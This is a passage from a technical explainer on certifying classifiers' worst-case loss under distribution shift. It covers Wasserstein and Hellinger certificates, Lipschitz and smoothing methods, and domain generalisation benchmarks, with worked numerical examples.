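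$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(Z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2+\mathbb E_P[\phi_\gamma(Z)]\Big\}.$$

(They write $\rho$ for the average squared cost, which is $\rho^2$ here.)

At the optimal penalty $\gamma$, the adversary uses exactly the budget $\rho^2$. This $\gamma$ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the budget. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, raising $\rho^2$ by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to the worst-case loss.

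A poorly chosen $\gamma$ loosens the bound but leaves it valid. If the inner search stops short of the supremum, however, $\phi_\gamma$ is too small, and the result may be lower than the real worst case. The method must therefore compute the inner supremum exactly or replace it with a provable upper bound.

### Ten points and a decision boundary

Consider ten equally likely examples, scored with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Their squared distances to the decision boundary are

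$$0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 2,\ 4,\ 4,\ 9,\ 9,\ 16.$$

The first example is on the boundary and counts as an error, so the error rate is 10%. If $\rho^2=0.6$ on average over the ten points, the adversary has a total of 6 to use. It causes the most errors by pushing the nearest correct points to the boundary, and the first four use $1+1+2+2=6$. With the original error, that makes five errors in ten, so the worst error rate in the ball is 50%.

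The dual gives the same answer. At $\gamma=0.3$, the adversary gains $1-0.3\times(\text{squared distance})$ by moving a point to the boundary, and leaves the point alone if this is negative. The ten values of $\phi_\gamma$ are 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and five zeros, which average 0.32. Adding $\gamma\rho^2=0.18$ gives 0.50. The table shows other values of $\gamma$.

| Price $\gamma$ | $\gamma\rho^2$ | Average of $\phi_\gamma$ | Certified error |
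|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 70% |

All five certificates are valid, and any $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 gives the exact answer. But if the inner search at $\gamma=0.3$ fails to find the boundary near the two points at squared distance 2, the average of $\phi_\gamma$ drops to 0.24 and the computed certificate to 42%. That certificate is invalid, because a distribution in the ball has an error rate of 50%.

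The adversary can also move part of a point's mass. With $\rho^2=0.7$, it has 1 unit left after the first four moves, which is enough to move a quarter of the mass of a point at squared distance 4 to the boundary. The worst error rate is then 52.5%.

In this example, the worst error rate within a given radius also depends on which distance defines the ball. The radius here is $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$. If no single point may move further than that, as in a single-input certificate, none of the nine correct points can reach the boundary and the error rate stays at 10%. If only the average distance moved has to stay within 0.77, as with $W_1$, the worst error rate is about 65%.

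### What sampling adds

In practice, we know $P$ only through a sample. Sinha and colleagues account for this by adding a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples and covers every model in the class at once. They acknowledge that the term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out when they plot their certificates.

The term can be much smaller for a model that is already trained. If the loss is between 0 and 1, so is $\phi_\gamma$, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. With 10,000 held-out examples and $\gamma$ fixed in advance, the certificate rises by only 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Computing $\phi_\gamma$ for a deep network is therefore usually harder than sampling enough images, because nobody can list the network's decision boundary as in the ten-point example. Researchers have dealt with this problem in three main ways.

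### Bounding how steep the loss is

The oldest route needs only a *Lipschitz constant* for the loss, a number $L$ such that moving an input by $d$ never changes the loss by more than $Ld$. Averaging this over a transport plan gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(Z)]\le\mathbb E_P[\ell(Z)]+L\epsilon.$$

The same bound covers the $W_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, which is smaller.

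A network is a chain of layers, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$. Brau and colleagues call the result overly pessimistic for ordinary networks. The product can be much larger than the network's true constant because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose a network has 20 layers acting on two features. The odd layers double the first feature and halve the second, and the even layers do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is $2^{20}$, or about a million. But the whole network returns its input unchanged, so its true constant is 1.

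One remedy is to build the network from layers that never stretch distances, so that the product is at most 1. Training then has to produce large margins within that limit, because a small $L$ is of little use if the scores hardly differ.

The 0/1 loss has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the decision boundary, so a Lipschitz certificate usually bounds a smoother loss, such as *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, since the correct label then has a probability of at most one half. If the certificate bounds the average cross-entropy by 0.3, the error rate is at most $0.3/\ln2\approx43\%$, though the real rate may be far lower.

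### Charging a fixed price for movement

Sinha and colleagues fix a large penalty $\gamma$, for which $\phi_\gamma$ is easy to compute, and then calculate the corresponding radius instead of choosing it in advance.

The method requires a smooth loss, whose gradient changes by at most $L_g$ times the distance moved. In one dimension, the loss then has a second derivative of at most $L_g$, and the penalty $-\gamma d^2$ adds $-2\gamma$. If $\gamma>L_g/2$, the sum is negative everywhere, so the adversary's objective has a single peak and gradient ascent is certain to reach it. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma\ge L_g$ because they allow for costs that curve less than the squared distance.

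For each example, training uses 15 steps of gradient ascent to find the most damaging position under the distance penalty $\gamma$, then updates the network's weights using the moved example. This takes five to ten times as long as ERM. The certificate is exact for the training sample when the squared radius equals the average squared distance the examples moved. At other radii, the bound is still valid but looser.

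The smoothness condition excludes networks built from *ReLUs*, the most common units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their slope jumps at zero, so no finite $L_g$ exists and no penalty, however large, guarantees a single peak. Sinha and colleagues also show, drawing on earlier work, that finding the worst perturbation for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such network. They instead use ELUs, which are similar units whose slope doesn't jump.

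In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the certificate stayed above the worst-case loss measured on test data and was almost equal to it near the achieved radius. The network was at least 99% accurate on unaltered digits, as were the networks they compared it with. But at the penalty they used, the objective had the required curvature for only 98% of the training examples. When they halved the penalty to cover larger shifts, more than 10% of the examples lacked that curvature. For those examples gradient ascent may miss the maximum, so the plotted curves are not strictly certificates. Sinha and colleagues accept that at low penalties their method becomes a heuristic, like the competing methods.

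Adding random noise to the input can restore smoothness. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a loss lies between 0 and $M$, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes it smooth with $L_g=2M/\sigma^2$. This holds for any network, including one with ReLUs.

Smoothness alone doesn't make the certified shifts large. An adversary who can gain at most $M$ never accepts a penalty above $M$, so no example moves further than $\sqrt{M/\gamma}$. At the smallest penalty coefficient that guarantees a single maximum, $\gamma=M/\sigma^2$, that distance is $\sigma$. Yang and colleagues measure the distance from $P$ to the noised inputs, so the noise also uses up part of the radius.

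### Randomising the input

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) avoid the inner search in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. Their model adds random noise to each input and classifies the result once. They can then bound the loss of accuracy without knowing anything about the network.

Take two inputs a distance $d$ apart and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The two clouds of noisy inputs overlap, and the share that does not overlap is

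$$\psi(d)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the bell curve. Wherever the clouds overlap, the classifier cannot tell which input it started from. Its chance of being right can therefore differ between the two inputs by at most $\psi(d)$. Averaging over a transport plan extends this to distributions. Because $\psi$ flattens out as $d$ grows, its average is at most its value at the average distance. If $W_1(P,Q)\le\epsilon$, accuracy therefore falls by at most

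$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

The drop is about 4 percentage points at $\epsilon=\sigma/10$, 20 points at $\sigma/2$, 38 at $\sigma$ and 68 at $2\sigma$. More noise makes the drop smaller, but it also makes the inputs harder to classify, which lowers the accuracy that the drop is subtracted from.

That trade-off is severe when the noise acts on individual pixels. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the noise typically moves it by about $55\sigma$ to certify a shift of only a fraction of $\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues reduce the problem by adding noise to a few parameters of a known transformation. Colour shifts have three parameters, one each for red, green and blue, and raising a parameter by 1 doubles the intensity of its channel. The distance between two images is the length of the smallest parameter change that turns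 one into the other, or infinite if no such change exists.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For colour shifts, one version of the model keeps a randomly chosen colour channel, rescales it so that its brightest value is 1 and sets the others to zero, so changing the relative strength of the channels doesn't affect what the classifier receives. The certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. For hue shifts, the model rotates every colour by the same random angle, so an earlier rotation has no effect, and the certified accuracy is 87.9% at every radius.

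Brightness and saturation have no such symmetry, and the certificate weakens as the shift grows. With parameter noise spread evenly between 0 and $a$, a shift of size $\epsilon$ lowers accuracy by at most $\epsilon/a$. One of their models used $a=12$, so a shift of 3 lowers its accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. A shift of 3 in brightness alone multiplies an image's average brightness by eight before rescaling, which is very visible.

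Kumar, Levine and colleagues stress in their 2023 conference paper, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, that the certified accuracy can exceed the measured accuracy of an unprotected model under the same kind of shift. This is a fair sign that the bounds are not vacuous. It doesn't show that certification improved the model, because the accuracy of a network simply trained on transformed images was about as high as the certified accuracy, or higher.

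The flat certificates for colour and hue come from removing the information that varies. This works when designers know in advance what will vary and the label doesn't depend on it. A new stain might resemble a colour shift, but a new hospital may also use a sharper lens or cut its tissue more thickly. If even a small share of patches changes in a way the chosen transformation cannot reproduce, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the certificate doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues say that changes such as weather patterns and facial expressions would need a better notion of distance. One response is to measure distance in a network's representation space.

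### Tighter bounds since 2025

A Lipschitz bound can be loose even when the Lipschitz constant is exact. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The loss has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1 and a slope of 1/2 beyond that, with the mirror image on the negative side, and all the data are at 2. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so the bound allows the loss to rise by $\epsilon$. But the loss can rise by only $\epsilon/2$, because reaching the steep part means moving to where the loss is lower.

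Le and colleagues show when this problem disappears for ReLU networks. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, one for each pattern of active units. The largest stretch over all reachable regions gives a much tighter constant than multiplying the stretch factors of the layers. They also construct a high-loss distribution by moving a small share of the data very far in a direction along which the loss keeps rising. If the steepest region extends forever in its steepest direction, the loss on this distribution approaches the upper bound, so the bound is exact.

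Checking every region is impractical for a large network, so the paper also gives a weaker version that checks only the regions containing data. The bound's exactness also depends on inputs being able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the worst-case distribution may include impossible images, and the bound may be loose for real ones.

They state a similar pair of bounds for networks with smooth units, but the lower one cannot hold as printed, because it would require the worst-case loss to keep growing in proportion to $\epsilon$. A smooth network with bounded scores has a bounded loss. This problem does not affect the upper bound. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, their explicit upper bound grows as the input size raised to the power of half the number of blocks. With 12 blocks, doubling the input size multiplies the bound by 64.

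*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the single constant with a curve that gives, for each distance $t$, the most the loss can rise when any one data point moves by up to $t$. To bound the worst case over a $W_2$ ball, Chu plots this rise against $t^2$, draws the lowest concave curve that lies above it, and reads off its height at $\rho^2$. The loss doesn't have to be continuous. In Le and colleagues' example, the analogous construction for $W_1$ gives the correct rise of $\epsilon/2$.

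On the ten points, the nearest correct example is at squared distance 1, so the rise jumps from 0 to 1 there. The lowest concave curve above it is a straight line up to that point, with a height of 0.6 at $\rho^2=0.6$. Adding the original 10% gives a certificate of 70%, while the true worst case is 50%. The bound is loose because it treats every point as if it were as vulnerable as the most vulnerable one. Chu also gives a lower bound that treats the points separately, which is 33% here. For deep networks the curve is hard to compute, so Chu uses a looser quantity calculated layer by layer. In a regression experiment, this quantity was tighter than the Lipschitz bound.

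Chu also warns against a popular shortcut, which multiplies the typical size of the loss's gradient by the radius. The result is accurate for very small shifts but is not an upper bound. In the ten-point example, the 0/1 loss is flat around all nine correct points, so the shortcut's estimate of the error rate stays at 10%.

### Sound verification and covariate shift

A *sound* verifier may overestimate the worst case but never underestimates it. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) combines such verifiers with Wasserstein bounds. The verifier replaces each ReLU with a simpler region that contains its true behaviour. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 1, for example, the relaxed output can be anything from the true output up to the straight line that rises from 0 at input −1 to 1 at input 1. At an input of 0 the true output is 0, but the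 relaxed one can be as high as 0.5. Maximising over this larger set is quick and can only overestimate the worst case, so the verifier is sound. Exact verifiers avoid the overestimate but take exponentially long on some networks.

However, their bound on loss under covariate shift does not always hold. It limits the rise in loss to the product of $\rho$, a constant for the loss function and a Lipschitz constant for the network, as long as the relation between input and label stays fixed. A model that calls every patch healthy has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the bound implies that its error rate can never rise. But if tumour tissue makes up 10% of the patches at one hospital and 50% at the next, the model's error rate rises from 10% to 50%, even though the relation between tissue and diagnosis is the same.

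The proof compares the model's outputs at two different inputs but uses the same label distribution for both. The bound is correct if each input keeps its label when it is shifted, as in the methods above. For covariate shift proper, the bound needs an extra term for how quickly the label distribution changes with the input, which cannot be computed from the network's weights.

### Measuring how loose a certificate is

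An attack searches for a distribution in the ball on which the model does badly. Whatever it finds is a lower bound on the worst case, so

$$\text{loss under the attack}\ \le\ \text{true worst loss}\ \le\ \text{certificate}.$$

Suppose an attack on the ten points finds only three of the four errors that the allowed shift can cause, and so reaches an error rate of 40%. The certificate computed with $\gamma=0.2$ is 54%, so it is at most 14 points too high. We cannot tell from the attack alone how much of that gap is due to the attack missing errors. In this example, the attack's error rate is 10 points below the true worst case and the certificate is 4 points above it. If the two numbers were equal, both would be exact.

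The attack has to use the same ball as the certificate. Bai, He and colleagues observed in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) that even researchers who trained models against shifts of a whole distribution had tested them with attacks that limit the change to each input separately. On the ten points, such an attack at the same radius finds no new errors, so it would make the exact certificate of 50% look 40 points too high.

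Bai and colleagues designed an attack that changes images more when they are far from the decision boundary and does not change misclassified images. They also estimate how much accuracy must remain, but their estimate is reliable only as the radius shrinks to zero, so it is not a certificate at any particular radius. Le and colleagues' attack splits each example's mass between two positions, so that part of it can move further while the average stays within the limit. This attack consistently did more damage than standard attacks. Le and colleagues conclude that the usual robustness leaderboards, which limit the change to each image separately, greatly overstate how robust models are to the shifts that Wasserstein certificates cover.

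## Can any model be certified without looking inside it?

Under a Wasserstein shift, an input can move to where the model does worse, so a Wasserstein certificate needs a bound on how the model behaves around its data. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid this by using a different distance. Their method needs only the model's losses on a sample of source data and an upper limit $M$ on the loss, so it works for any architecture and the model's owner doesn't have to reveal the weights.

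### Hellinger distance

If $P$ and $Q$ have densities $p$ and $q$, the *Hellinger distance* between them is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\frac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2dz}=\sqrt{1-\int\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,dz}.$$

The last integral is the *affinity*, which measures how much the distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, which makes the distance 0. If no example can occur under both, the affinity is 0 and the distance is 1.

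The Hellinger distance does not depend on how similar two examples are. In the earlier staining example, one hospital's patches had darkness 0 or 2 and the other's had 1 or 3. The Hellinger distance between those hospitals is 1, and it would still be 1 if the second hospital's patches were only 0.001 darker than the first's.

A shift within a Hellinger ball therefore mostly changes how often each kind of example occurs. It can also introduce new kinds, but these make up at most $1-(1-\rho^2)^2$ of the data, which is 2% at a radius of 0.1 and 17% at 0.3. We can assign these new examples the maximum loss when computing the bound, so the bound holds whatever the model predicts on them.

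### The Gram-matrix argument

The proof adapts a technique from quantum chemistry. It treats $\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt q$ as vectors of length 1, with the inner product $\langle u,v\rangle=\int u(z)v(z)\,dz$. Their inner product is the affinity. Let $f=M-\ell$, which is never negative. The average of $f$ under $P$ is also an inner product, $\langle\sqrt p,f\sqrt p\rangle$.

Now take the three vectors $\sqrt q$, $\sqrt p$ and $f\sqrt p$. Their *Gram matrix* is the table of all their inner products. Its determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span, so it cannot be negative. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the loss under $P$, and let $a$ be the affinity. Expanding the determinant gives a quadratic inequality, which implies that

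$$\langle\sqrt q,f\sqrt p\rangle\ \ge\ a(M-\mu)-\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sigma.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the same inner product from above:

$$\langle\sqrt q,f\sqrt p\rangle^2\ \le\ \mathbb E_Q[f]\,\mathbb E_P[f].$$

Combining the two and setting $a=1-\rho^2$ gives a bound for every $Q$ in the ball of radius $\rho$:

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ M-\frac{\big[a(M-\mu)-\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sigma\big]^2}{M-\mu}.$$

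This is a more compact form of Weber and colleagues' theorem. It holds as long as the expression in square brackets is not negative. At $\rho=0$ the bound equals the mean loss $\mu$. It rises with the radius and the variance, and reaches $M$ when the bracketed expression reaches zero.

No tighter bound is possible using only $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $M$. For any possible values of the three, there is a loss with only two values, one of them $M$, and a distribution in the ball for which the bound is reached.

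### Using a sample

In practice, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have to come from a sample. One cannot simply draw the ball around the sample itself, because a finite sample is at Hellinger distance 1 from any continuous distribution, including the one it came from. Weber and colleagues instead put upper limits on the mean and the standard deviation. If $n$ held-out losses have mean $\hat L$ and standard deviation $S$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

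$$\mu\le\hat L+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma\le S+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

The certificate uses these limits in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For example, suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 held-out examples. At a radius of 0.3 and 99% confidence, allowing for sampling error raises the certified error from 46.4% to 49.8%. For an error rate, the mean determines the variance, so one limit is enough, and an exact binomial limit gives a certified error of about 48%.

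Weber and colleagues' published combined formula omits the sampling term for the mean. At radius 0, it would imply that the true mean loss is almost never above the sample mean, although this happens about half the time. Directly substituting the two limits fixes the problem and raises the bound only slightly, since the missing term is 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 3.6 points for 2,000.

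### Certifying an error rate

With the 0/1 loss, $M=1$ and $\mu$ is the source error $\varepsilon$, so $\sigma^2=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The bound simplifies to

$$\varepsilon_Q\ \le\ \Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,a+\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{1-a^2}\Big)^2,\qquad a=1-\rho^2.$$

For a source error of 10% and a radius of 0.3, $a=0.91$ and $\sqrt{1-a^2}\approx0.415$. The bound is then $(0.316\times0.91+0.949\times0.415)^2\approx46\%$. The table gives the bound for other cases, without the allowance for sampling.

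| Source error | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.2$ | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 8% | 17% | 44% |
| 5% | 13% | 24% | 37% | 66% |
| 10% | 20% | 32% | 46% | 75% |
| 20% | 32% | 46% | 60% | 86% |

The certified error rises quickly even for small shifts. With a source error of 10%, a radius of 0.1 is enough to double the certified error, which reaches 100% at a radius of about 0.83.

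### What does a radius of 0.227 allow?

These radii are hard to interpret without an example. Under pure label shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the class proportions. If class $k$ has proportion $p_k$ before the shift and $q_k$ after it,

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_k\sqrt{p_kq_k}}.$$

Suppose half of one hospital's patches contain tumour and 80% of another's do. The affinity is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}+\sqrt{0.5\times0.2}\approx0.949$, so the distance is about 0.227. For a model with a source error of 10%, the certified upper bound on its error at this radius is 36%.

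Label shift alone cannot raise the error that much. In the worst case, all the errors are on tumour patches, and the model gets 20% of those wrong. When tumour patches become 80% of the data, the error rises to $0.8\times20\%=16\%$. Removing one of ten equally common classes is also a shift of 0.227 and can raise a 10% error to at most 11.1%.

The gap between 16% and 36% doesn't come from loose algebra, because some distribution in the ball does have an error rate of 36%. To construct it, multiply the weight of every example that the model gets wrong by 3.6, and the weight of every other example by about 0.71. The errors then make up 36% of the data. The affinity with the original distribution is

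$$\sqrt{0.1\times0.36}+\sqrt{0.9\times0.64}\approx0.949,$$

the same as before. If the model's errors are split evenly between the classes, this reweighting leaves the class proportions at 50/50. Pure label shift would then leave the error at 10%, but the certificate would still be 36%.

The certificate is therefore exact for its ball, but the ball includes many shifts that are irrelevant to someone worried only about class proportions. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap for label shift and say the same argument applies to covariate shift. But for covariate shift the gap can disappear. If every input has only one possible label, giving more weight to the examples the model gets wrong changes only how often each input occurs, so the worst distribution is itself a covariate shift.

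A narrower set of distributions gives a smaller bound. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, use the Hellinger distance to certify a model's loss on a population in which each label is equally common across groups such as men and women. They split the data into subpopulations by group and label. Their certificates were tight on six datasets when only the sizes of these subpopulations could change. They describe the certificates only as non-trivial when the data within each subpopulation could change too. In the tumour example, allowing only the class proportions to change would give a certificate of 16%, but computing it requires the error rate in each class as well as the overall error.

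### Experiments on large models

Because the method needs only a list of losses, Weber and colleagues could apply it to much larger models than earlier certificates could handle. They certified four classifiers at 99% confidence:

| Dataset | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | recognise 1,000 kinds of object | EfficientNet-B7 |
| CIFAR-10 | recognise ten kinds of object | DenseNet-121 |
| Yelp | classify reviews | BERT |
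| SNLI | judge whether one sentence follows from another | DeBERTa |

They describe the ImageNet results as the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at that scale. *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, Weber's 2023 doctoral thesis, repeats the experiments. Its plots for these four datasets stop at a radius of about 0.2, slightly less than the distance from a 50/50 split to an 80/20 split.

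They also certified AUC for pairs of classes, such as birds and horses. AUC compares an example from one class with an example from the other, so shifts in the two classes combine. A radius of 0.2 within each class becomes 0.28 for the pair.

To test the certificates, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random label shifts on CIFAR-10 and Yelp by thinning out classes, removing them or adding new ones. The measured errors stayed clearly below the certified limits. They point out that random shifts may miss the worst case, but the tumour example shows that the error under even the worst label shift can be far below the certified limit.

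The certificates came much closer to the measured errors on a version of ColoredMNIST. In the training data, digits from 0 to 4 were green and digits from 5 to 9 were red, while the test data swapped the colours. The classifier learned to use colour, so it was almost perfect on the training data and failed on the test data. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets in different proportions and found that the certificate was quite tight.

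The experiment's design explains this result. If a share $s$ of the mixture has swapped colours, its affinity with the training data is $\sqrt{1-s}$, and a model with no errors on the training distribution has a certified error of exactly $s$. A classifier that relies entirely on colour reaches this bound because it gets exactly the examples with swapped colours wrong. A classifier that used only digit shape, and also made no errors on the training distribution, would have the same certificate but make no errors on the mixture.

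### Comparison with Wasserstein certificates

Weber and colleagues also compared their certificate with two based on the Wasserstein distance, including that of Sinha and colleagues. They used two classes of points in the plane, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction, centred at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. The shift moved every point by the same vector $\delta$. Its Wasserstein distance is then the length of $\delta$, and its Hellinger distance is

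$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-e^{-\lVert\delta\rVert^2/8}}.$$

For small networks with 2 to 20 hidden layers, the Hellinger certificate was considerably tighter than the two Wasserstein certificates. The one from Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both became looser as the networks got wider or deeper. Network size affects the Hellinger certificate only through the mean and variance of the loss.

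The Hellinger certificate can be far from the real error in this setting. Moving every point by 2 in the same direction raises the best possible classifier's error from 2.3% to 25%, while the Hellinger certificate for that distance is 77%. The comparison also favours the Hellinger distance, because bell curves overlap however far they move. If each class were a few isolated points, even a tiny shift would have a Hellinger distance of 1, while the Wasserstein distance would remain tiny.

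### Why the certificate ranks models by source accuracy

For the 0/1 loss, the bound depends only on the source error and the radius. At any given radius, it rises with the source error until it reaches 100%, so below that limit a model with a lower source error has a lower certificate. If two generalisation methods both produce models with a source error of 5%, their certificates are identical, even if one model relies on the shape of objects and the other on their background.

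Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a more general result for balls defined by any *f-divergence*. The f-divergences are a family of measures based on the ratio of two densities, and they include the squared Hellinger distance. These balls exclude new kinds of example, so the adversary can only change the weights of existing ones. It raises the error most by putting more weight on whichever examples the model gets wrong. Worst-case error therefore ranks models in the same order as ordinary error, as long as the worst case is below 100%.

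The earlier example with shape and colour shows how misleading this order can be. Colour is right 90% of the time in the source domains and 10% of the time in a reversed domain. The affinity between the source and reversed domains is therefore $2\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.6$, which gives a Hellinger distance of about 0.632.

| Model | Source error | Certificate at $\rho=0.632$ | Error in the reversed domain |
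|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses shape | 25% | 98.6% | 25% |

Both certificates are valid, and the one for colour is exact. But choosing the model with the lower certificate would give more than three times the error in the reversed domain. The ball also contains a domain in which shape usually fails, and the certificate does not account for which of the two failures is more plausible.

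With a smoother loss, the certificate also depends on the variance, so it can distinguish two models with the same mean loss. Weber and colleagues take this to suggest that models with low variance generalise better. Lower variance does improve the worst case in the ball, but it measures only how losses are spread over the source data, not whether a model relies on a feature that will change.

Hu and colleagues instead propose restricting which shifts to consider. A user sorts the training data into groups, such as classes or collection sites, and assumes that only the sizes of the groups will change. They tested this with *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which trains a model to have a low worst-case loss over a set of distributions. In one of their datasets, Adult, the task is to predict income from census records.

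| Training method | Source error | Worst error when class proportions change |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| DRO over all reweightings in the ball | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| DRO over class proportions only | 18.7% | 19.1% |

DRO over the whole ball gave almost the same results as ERM. Restricting the ball to changes in class proportions produced a model with higher source error but much lower worst-case error. A certificate over the whole ball would rank that model last. The restriction helps only if the user chooses the right groups, and it doesn't protect against changes within them.

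### When two domains have nothing in common

In data with many features, small changes to each feature can add up to a large Hellinger distance. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values that are independent and normally distributed. Raising every value by a tenth of its standard deviation gives a distance of 0.989, and the certified error is then above 99.9% even for a model with no source errors. Neighbouring pixels in real images are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but the same problem has appeared in practice.

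Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization for a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried the Hellinger certificate on a network that forecasts a building's electricity use from the previous 96 hours. They shifted the readings by up to 2.55 kW, but the certificate gave no guarantee beyond about 0.35 kW. Their alternative bound was tighter and covered the whole range. However, it relies on a linear approximation fitted to the network's internal states, so it requires access to those states, and a proof about the approximation doesn't strictly cover the network itself.

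The problem is worst for the domains in the usual benchmarks. No photograph is also a pencil sketch, so photographs and sketches share no inputs and their Hellinger distance is 1. For a PACS network trained on art paintings, cartoons and photos, a ball that includes the sketches must have a radius of 1. The bound on the error rate is then 100%, however accurate the network is on the source styles. If half the images in a new domain are distributed like the source data and the other half are entirely new, the distance is about 0.54. A model with a source error of 10% is then certified to have an error of at most 80%.

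Estimating the distance to a real new domain is also difficult, and Weber calls this perhaps the method's most significant practical limitation. The distance can be smaller when measured between a network's internal features instead of between images, because a photograph and a sketch of a dog may have similar or even identical features. This requires access to those features, so the model is no longer a complete black box.

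## What did certification find about domain generalisation methods?

*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) proposed using certificates to compare domain generalisation methods without choosing test domains. It computed the worst loss a model could have at each distance from its source data, instead of averaging accuracy over a few held-out styles.

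The certification measured distance in *representation space*, the space of internal features a network computes before its final classifier. Many domain generalisation methods also work in this space, training the network to produce similar features for all its source domains in the hope that a new domain's features will be similar too.

Three of the four methods that Mehra and colleagues tested train a network to produce similar features across the source domains. Wasserstein matching (WM), which they put together from earlier ideas, penalises the squared Wasserstein distance between each source domain's features and those of the other sources. G2DM trains extra networks, called discriminators, to identify the source domain from the features, and trains the main network to produce features that make this difficult. CDAN works similarly, but its discriminators also use the class. The fourth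 method, VREX, penalises differences in loss between the source domains.

Each model had two source domains. For Rotated MNIST, these were upright digits and digits turned by 15°; for PACS, cartoons and sketches; and for VLCS, two of its four photo collections. For PACS and VLCS, Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet.

### Equal distances, unequal accuracy

Training on two of the four PACS styles leaves only two for testing. Mehra and colleagues made more test domains by distorting test images from the source domains. They used nine distortions for digits and twelve for PACS, such as noise, blur and contrast changes, and varied the severity to cover a range of distances.

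Accuracy fell with distance from the source data, as expected, but it could differ greatly between domains at about the same distance. A G2DM model scored about 90% on photos and 75% on art paintings, although both were about 1.2 units away on the scale defined below. In other cases, domains at similar distances differed by about 5 to 7 points. The ranking of methods also changed from domain to domain. On digits, WM compared well with the other methods when the digits were a different size, but less well when the images had *shot noise*, the grain seen in low-light photographs.

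How far the features move does not determine accuracy, because the direction also matters. If an image's features are 2 units from the decision boundary, moving them 2 units towards it is enough to cause an error, while moving them 2 units away makes the prediction safer.

*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2022) tested an influential 2007 theory that bounds a model's error in a new domain using its error in the source domain and a measure of how much the two domains differ. The theory did not tightly explain how well a large number of models trained by empirical risk minimisation performed outside their source domains on three datasets.

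The 15-point difference between photos and paintings has other possible causes. ImageNet pretraining may have helped on photos, and paintings may be harder to recognise. Either would be an example of how two domains at the same distance can differ in ways that affect accuracy. Mehra and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the worst loss at each distance, which doesn't depend on the choice of test domains.

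### How Cert-DG computes the worst loss

Their algorithm, Cert-DG, draws a $W_2$ ball of radius $\rho$ around the pooled source data in representation space. Let $z_i$ be the features of source example $i$ and $y_i$ its label, and let the final classifier compute the scores $Wz+b$. An adversary may move the features but not change the label. By the same duality as for earlier Wasserstein certificates, the worst loss in the ball is the minimum over $\gamma\ge0$ of $\gamma\rho^2$ plus the average of

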